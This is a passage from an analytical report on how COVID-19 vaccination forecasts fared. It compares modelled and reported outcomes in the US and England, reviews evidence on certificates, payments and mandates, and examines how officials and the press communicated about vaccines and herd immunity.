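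| National outcome | Projected, 70% coverage | Projected, 80% coverage | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak weekly cases | 414,000 | 349,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Peak weekly hospital admissions | 56,000 | 46,000 | 87,000 |
| Peak weekly deaths | about 5,900 | about 4,700 | 14,000 |
| Deaths, July to the end of 2021 | 96,000 | 75,000 | 199,000 by mid-December |

The projections for the two coverage levels differed by 21,000 deaths, but actual deaths exceeded the more pessimistic projection by at least 103,000, about five times as much. For cases at the peak, the error was eleven times the difference between the two coverage levels. Overestimating uptake cannot explain the error, because uptake on CDC's count was higher than in either scenario, which should have made the wave smaller than projected.

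This comparison may understate what vaccination could do, because the modelled wave was much too small. Truelove and colleagues projected that the higher coverage would reduce deaths by 22%. Applied to the 199,000 deaths that occurred, that would be about 44,000 fewer deaths, still less than half of the shortfall. Both scenarios also started from the same coverage on 3 July and diverged gradually, so many of the extra doses would have come too late to affect the peak. The 22% therefore estimates the effect of a better campaign from July onwards, not the effect of having 80% of eligible people already vaccinated when Delta arrived.

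In the models, projected cases depended more on how transmissible Delta was than on vaccine uptake. With 70% coverage and the more transmissible version of Delta, weekly cases peaked at about 23% of the previous winter's highest level. Raising coverage to 80% lowered the peak to about 20%. With the less transmissible version, the peaks were 13% and 9%.

The most important omission was probably waning immunity. Eight of the nine teams assumed that immunity from vaccination and infection did not fade over the six months, so their models had too few people left for Delta to infect. Truelove and colleagues also listed changes in behaviour, wrong assumptions about how well the vaccines blocked transmission, and quicker passage of Delta from person to person as possible reasons for the error. They could not say how much each contributed.

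The round was still useful as a warning. While Fauci expected only localised spikes, it projected a national wave that would peak in mid to late September, roughly when the real one did. Seven of the ten states with the highest projected case rates for July were also among the ten with the highest actual rates. In the ten states with the largest projected resurgences, a median of 56% of eligible people had received a first dose by 3 July, compared with 70% in the ten states with the smallest. Uptake therefore explained differences between states better than it explained why the whole country did worse than expected. Even between states it was only part of the explanation, since the models projected small waves in North and South Dakota, where coverage was low but many people had already caught the virus.

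The 95% interval for total deaths ran from 27,000 to 476,000 in the more pessimistic scenario, and the real figure was well inside it. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong, but also hard to plan with. Reported cases, however, were above the interval for cases in each of the first nine weeks.

### England's models and the 2021 reopening

British government modellers had been more doubtful from the start. In its paper of 9 December 2020, SPI-M-O warned that vaccination alone would not produce herd immunity unless the vaccines were highly effective against infection and transmission. Otherwise, herd immunity would also require further immunity from infection. SPI-M-O assumed that 95% of care home residents and 75% of other adults would take a vaccine, and modellers also ran one model with 50% uptake among adults under 50. Actual uptake was higher, and by the end of October 2021, 85% of adults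 in England had received two doses.

The higher uptake would not have changed SPI-M-O's conclusion. In its favourable example, 85% uptake instead of 75% would have raised the overall cut in transmission from 44% to 50%, but herd immunity required a cut of at least 63% even for the original virus. By SPI-M-O's arithmetic, high uptake was much more valuable for preventing deaths. It supposed that, among Britain's 5.69 million people aged 75 and over, a fifth of those without direct protection would catch the virus, 11% of those infected would die, and the vaccine was 90% effective against death. On those assumptions, 40,700 would die with 75% coverage, 23,800 with 90% and about 18,000 with 95%.

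The government then used models to decide when to lift restrictions in the four steps of its 2021 "roadmap". Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, reviewed six sets of projections that their University of Warwick group had produced. The early sets assumed too little uptake among older people, too much among the youngest adults, and a faster rollout than England achieved. Because older people were far more likely to die of COVID-19, the errors about uptake by age tended to make the projections of deaths too pessimistic.

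The February 2021 projections came reasonably close to the actual scale of hospital admissions because several errors partly cancelled out. The model did not include Delta and assumed faster vaccination than occurred, which made the projected wave too small. It also assumed that the vaccines would protect people less well than they did and that people would be less cautious than they were, which had the opposite effect. The May projections showed roughly steady admissions until the final step, but actual admissions began to climb that month, mainly because of Delta.

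The projections of 8 June proved too pessimistic. By then the model included Delta, and the government was deciding whether to remove the last legal limits on social contact on 21 June. Keeling and colleagues found that their default projection put hospital admissions too high because it underestimated both the vaccines and people's caution. It assumed that two Pfizer-BioNTech doses were 91% effective against hospital admission with Delta. Four weeks later they raised this to 98%, which lowered a vaccinated person's estimated risk from 9% to 2% of an unvaccinated person's. They had also run an optimistic version, and actual admissions stayed within its 95% range until September.

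The model also assumed that people would mix much more as soon as the law allowed it. Instead they relaxed slowly, with sudden changes that no scenario had included. Mixing rose during the European football championship in late June and early July, then dropped when very large numbers of people received contact-tracing alerts to isolate. Later versions assumed a more gradual return to normal but still did not model how people respond to risk.

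*Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants*, based on work reported that June, projected a large third wave if the final step went ahead on 21 June and a much smaller one if it came a month later. Nobody can test the first projection, the most important one, directly because the government postponed the step to 19 July. The delay may have prevented a serious wave, or caution and vaccination might have limited it anyway. The Warwick projection for a July reopening can be tested, and its default version was also too high. But the wave lasted longer than the model projected, with hospital admissions staying high for about four months instead of rising to a single peak and falling.

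### Uptake assumptions after the primary series

When the Hub turned to boosters and children, it began to base its assumptions on uptake of earlier doses. In *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years*, Borchering, Mullany and colleagues (2022) assumed that children aged 5 to 11 would take the vaccine at the same rate as those aged 12 to 17 in the same state. With no new variant, the models projected that vaccinating the younger children would prevent about 430,000 cases (7.2%) among people of all ages by March 2022. Deaths would be 9.2% lower, though the uncertainty range included zero. The models missed the rise in cases that began in November, before Omicron arrived. The scenarios had allowed for a more transmissible variant, but not for one that, like Omicron, made the vaccines much less effective.

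Past uptake was a poor guide to future uptake when people were losing interest in vaccination. In *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines*, Jung, Loo and colleagues (2024) made projections for the two years from April 2023. They assumed that each year's vaccine would be as popular as the first booster of autumn 2021, with coverage eventually reaching 65% of people over 65, 33% of younger adults and 9% of children. This is about 40% of all adults, but CDC surveys found that a little under a quarter of adults took the vaccine in each of the next two seasons. Jung and colleagues acknowledged that uptake of the updated 2022 booster had already been much lower than uptake of the first booster, so there was good reason to expect a shortfall.

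For the year from April 2024, the Hub switched to a more realistic upper limit for its coverage assumptions, the coverage recorded in the previous season (Scenario Modeling Hub, 2024). *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presented a 19th round in April 2026.

### How many deaths could more vaccination have prevented?

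The difference between two scenarios can be informative even when neither comes true. Modellers estimate the benefit of vaccinating more people by subtracting projected deaths in one scenario from those in the other. The table gives four such estimates. For 2022, the Hub compared a restricted booster campaign with an extended one.

| Estimate | Change in vaccination | Period | Deaths prevented | What it depends on |
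|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI-M-O | 75% to 90% of British people aged 75 and over | One wave | 16,900 | A fifth of those not directly protected catch the virus |
| Truelove and colleagues | 70% to 80% of eligible Americans | July 2021 to January 2022 | 21,000 | Almost no team allows for waning |
| Scenario Modeling Hub | Larger US booster campaign | 50 weeks from mid-2022 | 43,000 (range from 23,000 more deaths to 108,000 fewer) | No new variant, and untested updated vaccines |
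| Jung and colleagues | Yearly vaccine for all Americans instead of none | April 2023 to April 2025 | 49,000 (29,000 to 69,000) | Uptake matches the first booster, and the virus changes quickly |

These estimates cannot be added or ranked, because they cover different populations, periods and changes in coverage. The last is probably too high, as Jung and colleagues said, because uptake was lower than they assumed. The second is probably too low, because the real wave was much larger than the modelled one. None is close to the roughly 526,000 Americans who died of COVID-19 after June 2021. However, the estimates do not show the most that vaccination could have achieved, because none describes full vaccination of everyone at risk.

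The number of deaths prevented depends heavily on who receives the extra doses. In the Jung projections, vaccinating only people over 65 prevented 33,000 of the 49,000 deaths. In SPI-M-O's example, raising coverage among the over-75s by 15 percentage points meant vaccinating about 850,000 more people and prevented one death for every 50 of them. A general campaign that reached mostly healthy young adults would have prevented far fewer deaths per dose.

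The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many deaths a fairer global supply could have prevented. In December 2021, poorer countries turned down 100 million or more donated doses, enough for 50 million people, mostly because the doses were close to expiry. If a tenth of them had arrived in time and gone to unvaccinated people facing the same risks as the over-75s in SPI-M-O's example, about 99,000 fewer people would have died. The true figure could be much lower, because poorer countries have younger populations and many people there had already been infected. It could also be higher if more of the doses had reached people at high risk, or if they had arrived before the Delta wave.

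## Studies of mandates, passes and incentives, and the difficulty of forecasting policy

In July 2021, 54% of people in France had received at least one dose of a vaccine. By the end of the year 78% had, and about half of the increase probably came from a new rule requiring proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test to enter restaurants, bars and other public places. The polls of 2020 had mostly asked whether people would take a vaccine, not how they would respond if cafés turned away the unvaccinated. In November 2021, the US federal government ordered large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested, but the Supreme Court blocked the order ten weeks later.

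Vaccination coverage and restrictions both depend on governments, which react to the epidemic, to courts and to voters. A forecast that assumes policy will stay the same is therefore likely to fail over any period long enough for a government to change it.

### COVID certificates in Europe

Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer studied six countries that introduced COVID-19 certificates in 2021. They compared each one with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of similar countries without certificates, to estimate what would have happened without the rule. The University of Oxford's *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage* (2021) reports an estimated 243,151 extra doses per million people in Israel, 127,823 in France, 66,382 in Italy and 64,952 in Switzerland, from 20 days before each rule took effect to 40 days after. Germany and Denmark showed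 no significant increase.

Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*, used a model of how new products spread. In this model, some people decide independently to get vaccinated and others follow the people around them, until few willing people remain unvaccinated. For the period up to the end of 2021, the researchers projected what uptake would have been without certificates, and attributed the difference between that projection and actual uptake to the certificates. They also quote time-series estimates by Karaivanov and colleagues, which end at 31 October. The three right-hand columns of the table give each team's estimate in percentage points of the whole population.

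| Country | First-dose coverage at announcement | Coverage at end of 2021 | Oliu-Barton and colleagues | Mills and Rüttenauer | Karaivanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 78.2% | 13.0 (9.7 to 14.9) | 12.8 (8.8 to 18.8) | 8 |
| Germany | 62.5% | 73.5% | 6.2 (2.6 to 6.9) | 2.5 (−4.3 to 6.7) | 4.7 |
| Italy | 61.6% | 80.1% | 9.7 (5.4 to 12.3) | 6.6 (2.6 to 12.7) | 12.1 |

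The three teams studied different periods, so their estimates need not match, but all found gains in France and Italy and a smaller gain in Germany. By the first team's estimates, certificates account for 52 to 56% of the rise in each country after the announcement.

The main weakness of the diffusion model is that its estimate of the certificates' effect includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time. Delta was spreading that summer, which gave people another reason to get vaccinated. Oliu-Barton and colleagues checked their results with synthetic controls, which allow for shocks common to all countries, and got consistent estimates up to the end of September. After that, too many countries had certificates for the comparison to work. The researchers said their analysis could not directly establish cause. Mills and Rüttenauer's figures are a flawed measure of coverage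 because they count doses, so a person who took two in the period is counted twice.

The same team estimated that French coverage would have reached only 65.2% without certificates. If everyone with a first dose went on to complete the course, the extra 13 points could have been enough for herd immunity against the original virus, but not against Delta. For the original virus, with an R0 of 3 and a vaccine that cuts transmission by 95%, the extra coverage lowers the number of people each case infects from 1.14 to 0.77, so the epidemic shrinks instead of growing. For Delta, with an R0 of 6 and a vaccine that cuts transmission by 70%, it lowers that number only from 3.3 to 2.7, so the epidemic still grows.

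Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated that certificates prevented about 32,000 hospital admissions and 4,000 deaths in France by the end of 2021, and that deaths over the period would have been 32% higher without them. These figures cover only the direct protection of the people vaccinated, leaving out any effect on transmission and any extra mixing by people who felt safe in restaurants that required certificates.

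### Why the effects differed

Starting coverage explains part of the difference between countries, because a country that has already vaccinated most of its willing people has fewer left to persuade. France started with the lowest coverage of the three countries and gained the most in two of the three teams' estimates, though Karaivanov and colleagues found a larger gain in Italy. But Germany and Italy started within a percentage point of each other, and Italy gained more in every estimate. Italy's central government announced one rule for the whole country, while Germany required certificates only in regions with more than 35 new cases per 100,000 people a week, and enforcement varied between its states. The German effect became significant only in late November, when the government extended the requirement to workplaces. In Denmark, a limited supply of vaccine may have hidden any effect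 on demand.

The effect also depended on age. Mills and Rüttenauer found the largest increases among people under 30. Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated that certificates raised coverage among people over 60 by 8.9 percentage points in France and 4.4 in Italy, less than in each country's population as a whole. A certificate therefore prevents fewer deaths per extra dose than it would if the extra doses were spread evenly across ages, though the gain among older people in France was still large.

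Studies also reach different conclusions because they measure different outcomes. The review *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* found that 12 of 16 studies linked certificates to higher uptake or willingness. Another review, *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, found more consistent results for actual vaccination than for stated intentions. Some people who said in surveys that a pass would make them less likely to get vaccinated may have been objecting to the policy rather than predicting their own behaviour.

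Effects on infection are harder to establish, because governments often introduced certificates when cases were already rising. *The impact of COVID-19 certification mandates on the number of cases* found that cases fell after certification in every UK country except England. It could not separate the effect of certificates from that of other measures, and Omicron's arrival may explain the English result.

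### Payments and lotteries

The best evidence on payments comes from a randomised trial in Sweden. For *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021) recruited 8,286 people aged 18 to 49 from a survey panel between May and July 2021, as their age groups became eligible. They offered one randomly chosen group 200 kronor, about $24, for taking a first dose within 30 days, and checked vaccinations in national records. In the control group, 71.6% took a dose within 30 days, and the payment raised that by 4.2 percentage points after adjustment. The difference persisted for at least 50 days, so the payment did more than bring appointments forward by a week or two.

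Three other groups received no money, but wrote down whom their vaccination would help, thought of arguments for vaccination, or took a quiz about the vaccines. Together, these exercises raised vaccination by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and raised stated intentions somewhat more. If researchers had measured only intentions, thinking of arguments would have looked nearly as effective as the payment.

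About 15% of the people who would not otherwise have taken a dose in time did so because of the payment. People who would have been vaccinated anyway were paid too, so each additional vaccination cost about $430 in payments. Campos-Mercade and colleagues noted that this money is a transfer to citizens rather than a loss to society. A government might consider the price low during a wave. The trial tested only one amount, at the start of eligibility, in a country with average European coverage. The same payment might have less effect on people who had been refusing for six months. Across the COVID-19 studies in *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage*, payments had more effect on undecided people than on those who refused.

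Ohio offered vaccinated adults a chance to win $1 million each week. The state announced the lottery on 12 May 2021, the day the CDC recommended the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for children aged 12 to 15. A simple comparison of vaccinations before and after the announcement would therefore count some of those children's vaccinations as an effect of the lottery. Studies that compared Ohio with other places had conflicting results on whether the lottery raised vaccination at all. Even a good estimate for Ohio would not show the effect of a guaranteed payment, because almost everyone who enters a lottery receives nothing.

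### Did American mandates reduce later uptake?

American mandates mostly covered particular jobs or cities, and studies found that they had smaller effects than European certificates. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* examined 16 jurisdictions, including Washington, DC, that required health workers to get vaccinated in 2021. Coverage among those workers started at 84 to 88% and rose by 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points in the first four weeks after the announcement. Between a fifth and a half of the unvaccinated workers therefore took a vaccine, which is a large response from a reluctant group, but they were too few to change a state's overall vaccination rate much.

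City vaccine mandates for restaurants and other indoor venues appear to have had less effect. A study of nine cities found no consistent evidence that they raised first-dose uptake or reduced cases or deaths, according to Pharmacy Times' *US Vaccine Mandates During COVID-19 Did Not Raise Vaccination Rates*. Elijah Neilson, one of the study's authors, pointed out that coverage was already high and many of those still unvaccinated were deeply resistant. People could also eat in the next town, as Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* notes. It adds that New York City dismissed 1,430 municipal workers for refusing to comply with its mandate.

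Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024) made the more serious charge that state mandates had reduced people's willingness to take other vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*, they compared weekly vaccination in 19 states during the two months before and the two months after each state's mandate, and found no significant change. They also found that the mandate states had lower uptake of boosters, and of influenza vaccine among both adults and children, than 22 states that had banned vaccine requirements.

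The first result is weak evidence about whether mandates work on the people they cover, because these mandates applied to groups such as state employees. If a mandate covers 5% of a state's adults and raises their vaccination coverage by six percentage points, the state's adult coverage rises by 0.3 points. Rains and Richards acknowledged that they could not detect small effects.

The second result depends on Rains and Richards's decision to adjust for differences in states' COVID-19 vaccination rates. If two states both reach 75%, one voluntarily and the other only with a mandate, residents of the second were more hesitant to begin with. Fewer of them will therefore take a voluntary booster, even if the mandate put nobody off. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran the analysis without that adjustment. All three differences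 reversed, and mandate states had significantly higher uptake of boosters and of influenza vaccine in both age groups.

Fitzgerald does not conclude that mandates raised later uptake, because states that imposed mandates differed from states that banned them in many other ways. The 1,025 observations in the booster analysis come from only 41 states. The bans may also have affected uptake in the comparison group. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* reports that governors' orders banning proof-of-vaccination requirements increased vaccination. If so, a mandate state could fall behind a ban state even if its mandate did no harm.

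The Swedish payment trial provides a cleaner test of payments because it made the offer at random, so people who received it and those who did not should otherwise have been alike. Researchers later checked who took an unpaid second dose and surveyed participants' attitudes and health behaviour. The paper's title states the result: *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*. The trial tested payments, not threats of dismissal, so it cannot rule out that mandates cause resentment.

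The political reaction is easier to document than any effect on individuals. CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* reports that nearly one in ten of the antivaccine state bills researchers tracked became law. Those laws could lower vaccination coverage years after the mandates have ended, an effect that no study of boosters in 2021 and 2022 would detect.

### The workplace rule, from estimate to stay

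The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) published an emergency rule on 5 November 2021. It required employers with at least 100 staff either to mandate vaccination or to make unvaccinated workers wear masks and take weekly tests. The rule covered about 84 million workers. OSHA estimated that about 32 million of them were unvaccinated, and expected the rule to lead about 23 million of those to get vaccinated.

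That estimate assumed that more than 70% of the unvaccinated workers would comply by getting vaccinated. Under the health-worker mandates, between a fifth and a half of the remaining unvaccinated workers had done so, and the same share under the OSHA rule would be 6 to 16 million people. Health workers had started from higher coverage, so those left may have been harder to persuade, but the OSHA rule let employers offer testing as an alternative. The estimate was probably too high, though even 6 million more vaccinated workers would have been a substantial gain.

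The larger uncertainty was whether the rule would survive in court. A federal appeals court suspended it the day after publication, and another reinstated it on 17 December. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three, holding that OSHA could regulate workplace hazards but not a general risk of daily life. That day the court also allowed a separate federal mandate for health workers, and states without their own mandates then began to follow it.

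Someone who trusted OSHA's estimate in November and gave the rule an even chance of surviving in court would have expected 11.5 million extra vaccinations. That figure is the average of 23 million if the rule was upheld and zero if it was struck down, so it matched neither outcome. A useful forecast had to give both numbers and the probability that the rule would survive.

The American rule may still have had some effect despite the court's decision. In France, 44% of the extra doses that Mills and Rüttenauer found came before the certificate rule took effect, as people prepared for it. Some American employers and workers presumably acted between the September announcement and the January ruling. CDC's count of adults with a first dose rose that autumn, but the rule's effect on the total can't be separated from the effects of misrecorded boosters and the Delta wave.

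### Austria's general mandate

*An Overview of Strategies to Improve Vaccination Compliance* describes Austria as the only European country to make vaccination compulsory for all adults. Greece and Italy compelled only older age groups and certain professions. The Austrian law took effect in February 2022, but the government suspended it in March, before the authorities had begun to issue fines, and later abolished it. *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue* links the withdrawal to growing polarisation over the mandate. By August 2022, 77.1% of people in Austria had completed the primary series.

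*Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* found that daily doses in Austria fell continuously after the mandate. This isn't good evidence that compulsion backfired, because the study did not allow for changes in how many doses people needed, many Austrians had recently taken a booster, and the law was never enforced. The case is more useful as an example of how hard policy is to forecast, since even a law that parliament had passed did not last long enough to be applied.

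### Changes in official advice

Official advice also changed faster than most timelines allowed. On 13 May 2021, the CDC told fully vaccinated Americans that they could stop wearing masks in most indoor places. On 27 July, by which time Delta had become dominant, it advised them to wear masks indoors again wherever transmission was substantial or high. A forecast that vaccinated people would no longer need masks by June held for about as long as the Hub's May projections of falling cases.

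Booster policy changed several times in just over three months. On 18 August 2021, federal health officials announced boosters for all adults, to start on 20 September and be given eight months after the second dose. In mid-September the FDA's advisers voted against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, and supported them only for older people and those at high risk. Later that month the CDC recommended them for those groups, six months after the second dose instead of eight. The CDC opened boosters to all adults on 19 November, and ten days later, after Omicron appeared, strengthened its advice to say that every adult should have one. A forecaster in December 2020 would have had to predict both that protection would wane and how regulators would respond to incomplete evidence of it.

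The next policy reversal had little to do with the epidemic. In May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), whose advice CDC normally follows, and appointed others. According to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026), the new committee voted to replace the routine recommendation for adults and children with "shared clinical decision making", in which patients or parents decide with a health professional.

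On 16 March 2026 a federal judge put the new committee's appointments and all its votes on hold, according to KFF's *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes*. The health department has asked for an expedited appeal. Medical societies that brought the case say the order also overturned the May 2025 directive, according to the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026).

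The latest federal position is broader than what the committee voted for. CDC's *2026-2027 COVID-19 Vaccination Guidance for People Who Are Not Immunocompromised* (2026), updated on 23 September, recommends a vaccine for every adult. For children aged six months to 17 years, it recommends one routinely only if their immune systems are moderately or severely weakened, and leaves the choice for other children to shared decision making. *Guidelines on COVID-19 vaccines for this respiratory season* (2026), from the independent pharmacists' association NCPA, reports that CDC has kept its July 2025 schedule in force because of legal uncertainties. Because the FDA narrowed its approvals in August 2025, CDC now recommends the vaccine "off-label", meaning outside the terms of its approval, for some healthy younger adults.

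That position may not last. In *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 10 November 2026), Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, says that the committee could not meet and that vaccine policies had stalled. The health department is taking nominations for new members until the end of December. In autumn 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have expected the recommendation for adults to keep narrowing, but a lawsuit made that forecast wrong within a year.

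### Models in which people and governments react

Epidemic models have represented policy and behaviour in three ways. Some use a fixed schedule, in which people resume normal contact on a set date. Others run several schedules as separate scenarios. The Scenario Modeling Hub did this, though its evaluators could not check the schedules. Feedback models assume that people and governments become more cautious as deaths rise and relax as deaths fall.

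A simple version shows what feedback changes. Let R be the number of people each case would infect if everyone behaved normally, given current immunity. Suppose that precautions divide this number by 1 + D/K, where D is daily deaths and K is the level of deaths at which people halve transmission. The epidemic stops growing when the result equals 1, which happens when:

D = K × (R − 1)

If K is 1,000 and R is 2, deaths level off at 1,000 a day. If vaccination lowers R to 1.5, they level off at 500. But a vaccine that only halved the risk of death for each infected person would leave both K and R unchanged. People would relax until infections had doubled, and deaths would return to 1,000 a day. Deaths would stay at that level only until the extra infections had built up enough immunity to lower R. A model with fixed behaviour would predict half as many deaths from the start. In reality, people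 react to deaths after a delay, which tends to produce waves rather than a steady level.

Modeling how people react to an epidemic seems to improve forecasts several months ahead. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, compared models that had submitted projections of US deaths to the CDC. Models that projected people's reactions tended to do better at long range, as did those that represented transmission explicitly instead of extrapolating trends. The researchers then built a very simple model in which the perceived risk of death continuously changes transmission. Up to 20 weeks ahead, it was about as accurate as the best models in the CDC collection.

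The comparison between models shows only a correlation, since teams that modelled behaviour may have been better in other ways. The simple model is stronger evidence because it did well with few other features, but its designers already knew which features had helped. It also cannot predict a new variant or a court ruling.

Critics object that feedback adds parameters that are hard to estimate. In the equation above, a 50% error in K produces a 50% error in projected deaths, and K can change. The French government announced its second lockdown in October 2020, when intensive care units held 44.9 COVID-19 patients per million people. It announced its third five months later, at 74.8 per million. At the end of 2021 the figure was 52.4, and France did not lock down. A model fitted to the second lockdown would have predicted another that winter, while a model fitted to the third would not. Oliu-Barton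 and colleagues estimated that without certificates there would have been 76.1 patients per million in intensive care, more than at either earlier announcement.

*Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* (Osi and Ghaffarzadegan, 2024) tested the objection with simulated epidemics whose true parameters were known. Even with the right model and accurate data on the disease, estimates of how people react were biased if the data covered only the first wave, because people react with a long delay. Small amounts of data on behaviour, such as how much people travel, improved the estimates considerably early in an epidemic. Models that left out behaviour could fit the early growth well, but made large errors after the first peak.

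## What officials told the public, and experiments on how such messages work

In December 2020, American health officials said the vaccines might not stop transmission, but in July 2021 the president told a television audience that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19. In one experiment, an overconfident message about a vaccine gained no extra support at first and lost more trust once people learned it was wrong. It is much harder to show that such messages caused the later fall in booster uptake, which has several other likely explanations.

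### How Fauci's threshold rose

Early in the pandemic, Fauci, like most experts, usually said that herd immunity would require 60 to 70% of the population to be immune. Around late November 2020 he began to say 70 to 75%, and by mid-December he was saying 75 to 85% (Governing, *75 to 85% would have to get vaccinated to have herd immunity*, 15 December 2020).

He explained the change in a New York Times article of 24 December, which Deccan Herald reprinted as *How much herd immunity is enough*. He said he had made it partly because of new science and partly because of a gut feeling that the country was ready to hear what he really thought. He had said 70 to 75% when only about half of Americans were telling pollsters they would take a vaccine. When that share reached 60% or more in newer polls, he thought "I can nudge this up a bit", and raised his figure to 80 and then 85%. He believed the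 real range was 70 to 90%, but would not say 90% because it might discourage people.

Three days later he gave CNN a different account, saying that he had worked from a comparison with measles and not from polls, according to KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%*. PLOS also defended the higher figure, arguing that more transmissible variants raise the threshold. Variants can explain only part of the change, because Fauci had begun raising his figure before Britain announced its new variant in mid-December.

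The higher range was scientifically defensible. The threshold formula gives 60 to 70% immunity for an R0 of 2.5 to 3.3, and 75 to 85% for an R0 of 4 to 6.7. Epidemiologists told the New York Times that R0 could reach 4, 5 or even 6 where people gathered without masks. Lipsitch agreed that the threshold might be 85% or more, but called this a "guesstimate". Katherine O'Brien, WHO's director of immunisation, declined to give a figure, saying "We should say we just don't know." Fauci's critics still had a fair complaint, because outsiders could not tell how much of each increase in his estimate came from epidemiology and how much from polling.

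### From lower risk to no risk

In December 2020, the public received clear warnings about the limits of vaccination. Fauci called vaccines a complement to other health measures, not a substitute for them. At Harvard the same day, George Daley said, "Vaccine mistrust is dangerous, but so is overconfidence", the Harvard Gazette reported. The Los Angeles Times article *Can COVID-19 vaccines get us to herd immunity?* (2020) warned that the virus could surge again if the vaccines lost effectiveness over time.

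Official claims became firmer in spring 2021, when the first good data on infection arrived. On 29 March, Rochelle Walensky, then director of CDC, told MSNBC that the agency's data suggested "vaccinated people do not carry the virus, don't get sick". The data showed that two doses of an mRNA vaccine cut infections by 90%, according to *Can vaccinated people spread the virus?* (2021), a New York Times report. Walensky also urged vaccinated people to keep wearing masks. On 1 April, a CDC spokesperson said she had spoken broadly, some vaccinated people could get COVID-19, and the evidence on whether they could spread it was unclear. Fortune's *It’s official vaccinated people don’t transmit COVID-19* (2021), published the same day, repeated her claim.

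Fauci was more careful. In a 16 May interview, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2021), he said that a vaccinated person becomes "a dead end to the virus", but also that transmission was very unlikely, though "not impossible". Later that month Walensky told a Senate committee that vaccinated people who became infected "can't give it to anyone else". KION's *Four times Walensky’s comments were out of step with CDC guidance* pointed out that CDC's website still said only that vaccines reduced the risk of spreading the virus.

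Biden made the strongest claim, on 21 July, when Delta was already dominant. "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations," he said, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a CNN Town Hall with Don Lemon* (2021). Earlier that evening he had said that vaccinated people who caught the virus would probably have no symptoms, which was closer to the truth. Sherman (2021), in *Joe Biden exaggerates efficacy of COVID-19 vaccines*, rated the later remark half true.

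Six days after Biden spoke, CDC advised vaccinated people in much of the country to wear masks indoors again. Natural News, a conspiracy website, then reported that the agency had called the vaccines "failing" and vaccinated people "superspreaders", according to Snopes' *Did CDC Say That COVID-19 Vaccines Are ‘Failing’?*

Some scientists shared the officials' confidence. A Japan Times columnist recalled in April 2022 that nearly all the scientists she had interviewed in early 2021 expected vaccines to end the pandemic through herd immunity. The immunologist Danny Altmann told her that scientists had underestimated how quickly a virus could evolve while infecting so many people.

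### Five kinds of error

Journalists and analysts made some of these errors, and officials made others.

Headlines can leave out the conditions attached to a forecast. The Harvard Gazette's headline about Fauci's forecast gave only the dates, although the article's second paragraph explained that the forecast depended on how many Americans took a vaccine.

News reports can also present a target as a forecast. KTVU said Operation Warp Speed had "projected" what was in fact its target for December 2020, which it missed. Officials had added to the confusion by sounding confident of reaching it. The White House was more careful about its vaccination goal of 70% of adults by 4 July. In a briefing transcribed by Rev (2021), an official said only that Americans had "a very good chance" of meeting it.

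Another error is treating efficacy against disease as protection against infection. When Fauci explained his threshold to CNN, he compared a measles vaccine about 98% effective with a COVID-19 vaccine about 94% effective. But the 94% figure was for protection against illness, and less than three weeks earlier he had said nobody yet knew whether the vaccines prevented infection or transmission.

Kenan Institute's *Wrangling Herd Immunity for a Return to the Office* (2021) noted that experts commonly cited a herd immunity threshold of 60 to 80%, but summarized this as "near 70 percent" before estimating when the country would reach it. An R0 of 2.5 gives the low end of that range and an R0 of 5 the high end, so the single figure does not show a twofold difference in how readily the virus spreads.

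Finally, a speaker can choose a figure for its effect on the audience, as Fauci partly did with the threshold. This error is the hardest for readers to correct, because no document showed what threshold Fauci would have given if he had ignored the polls. Anyone who looked up the Harvard article, by contrast, could find the missing condition.

Walensky's mistake was simpler than any of these. Her data did measure infection, but she described a 90% reduction as if it were complete.

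### The case for simple messages, and the reply

Morris (2021), in *Scientists protest CDC Director's upbeat vaccine comments*, argued that Walensky's statement was largely accurate given the evidence she had. He added that caution can also do harm, because detailed accounts of risk can lead people to underestimate how well a vaccine works. Only 17% of Americans were fully vaccinated at the time, so a simple message could save lives if it persuaded hesitant people to get a dose a few weeks sooner.

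Others defended the herd immunity goal on similar grounds. In May 2021 Fauci said he had stopped using the term in its classic sense, because people thought infections would not fall until the country reached "this mystical level". The Daily Beast's *Dr. Fauci Shouldn’t Have Publicly Dismissed Herd Immunity* replied that people needed a shared goal, and that the country could still reach herd immunity that year.

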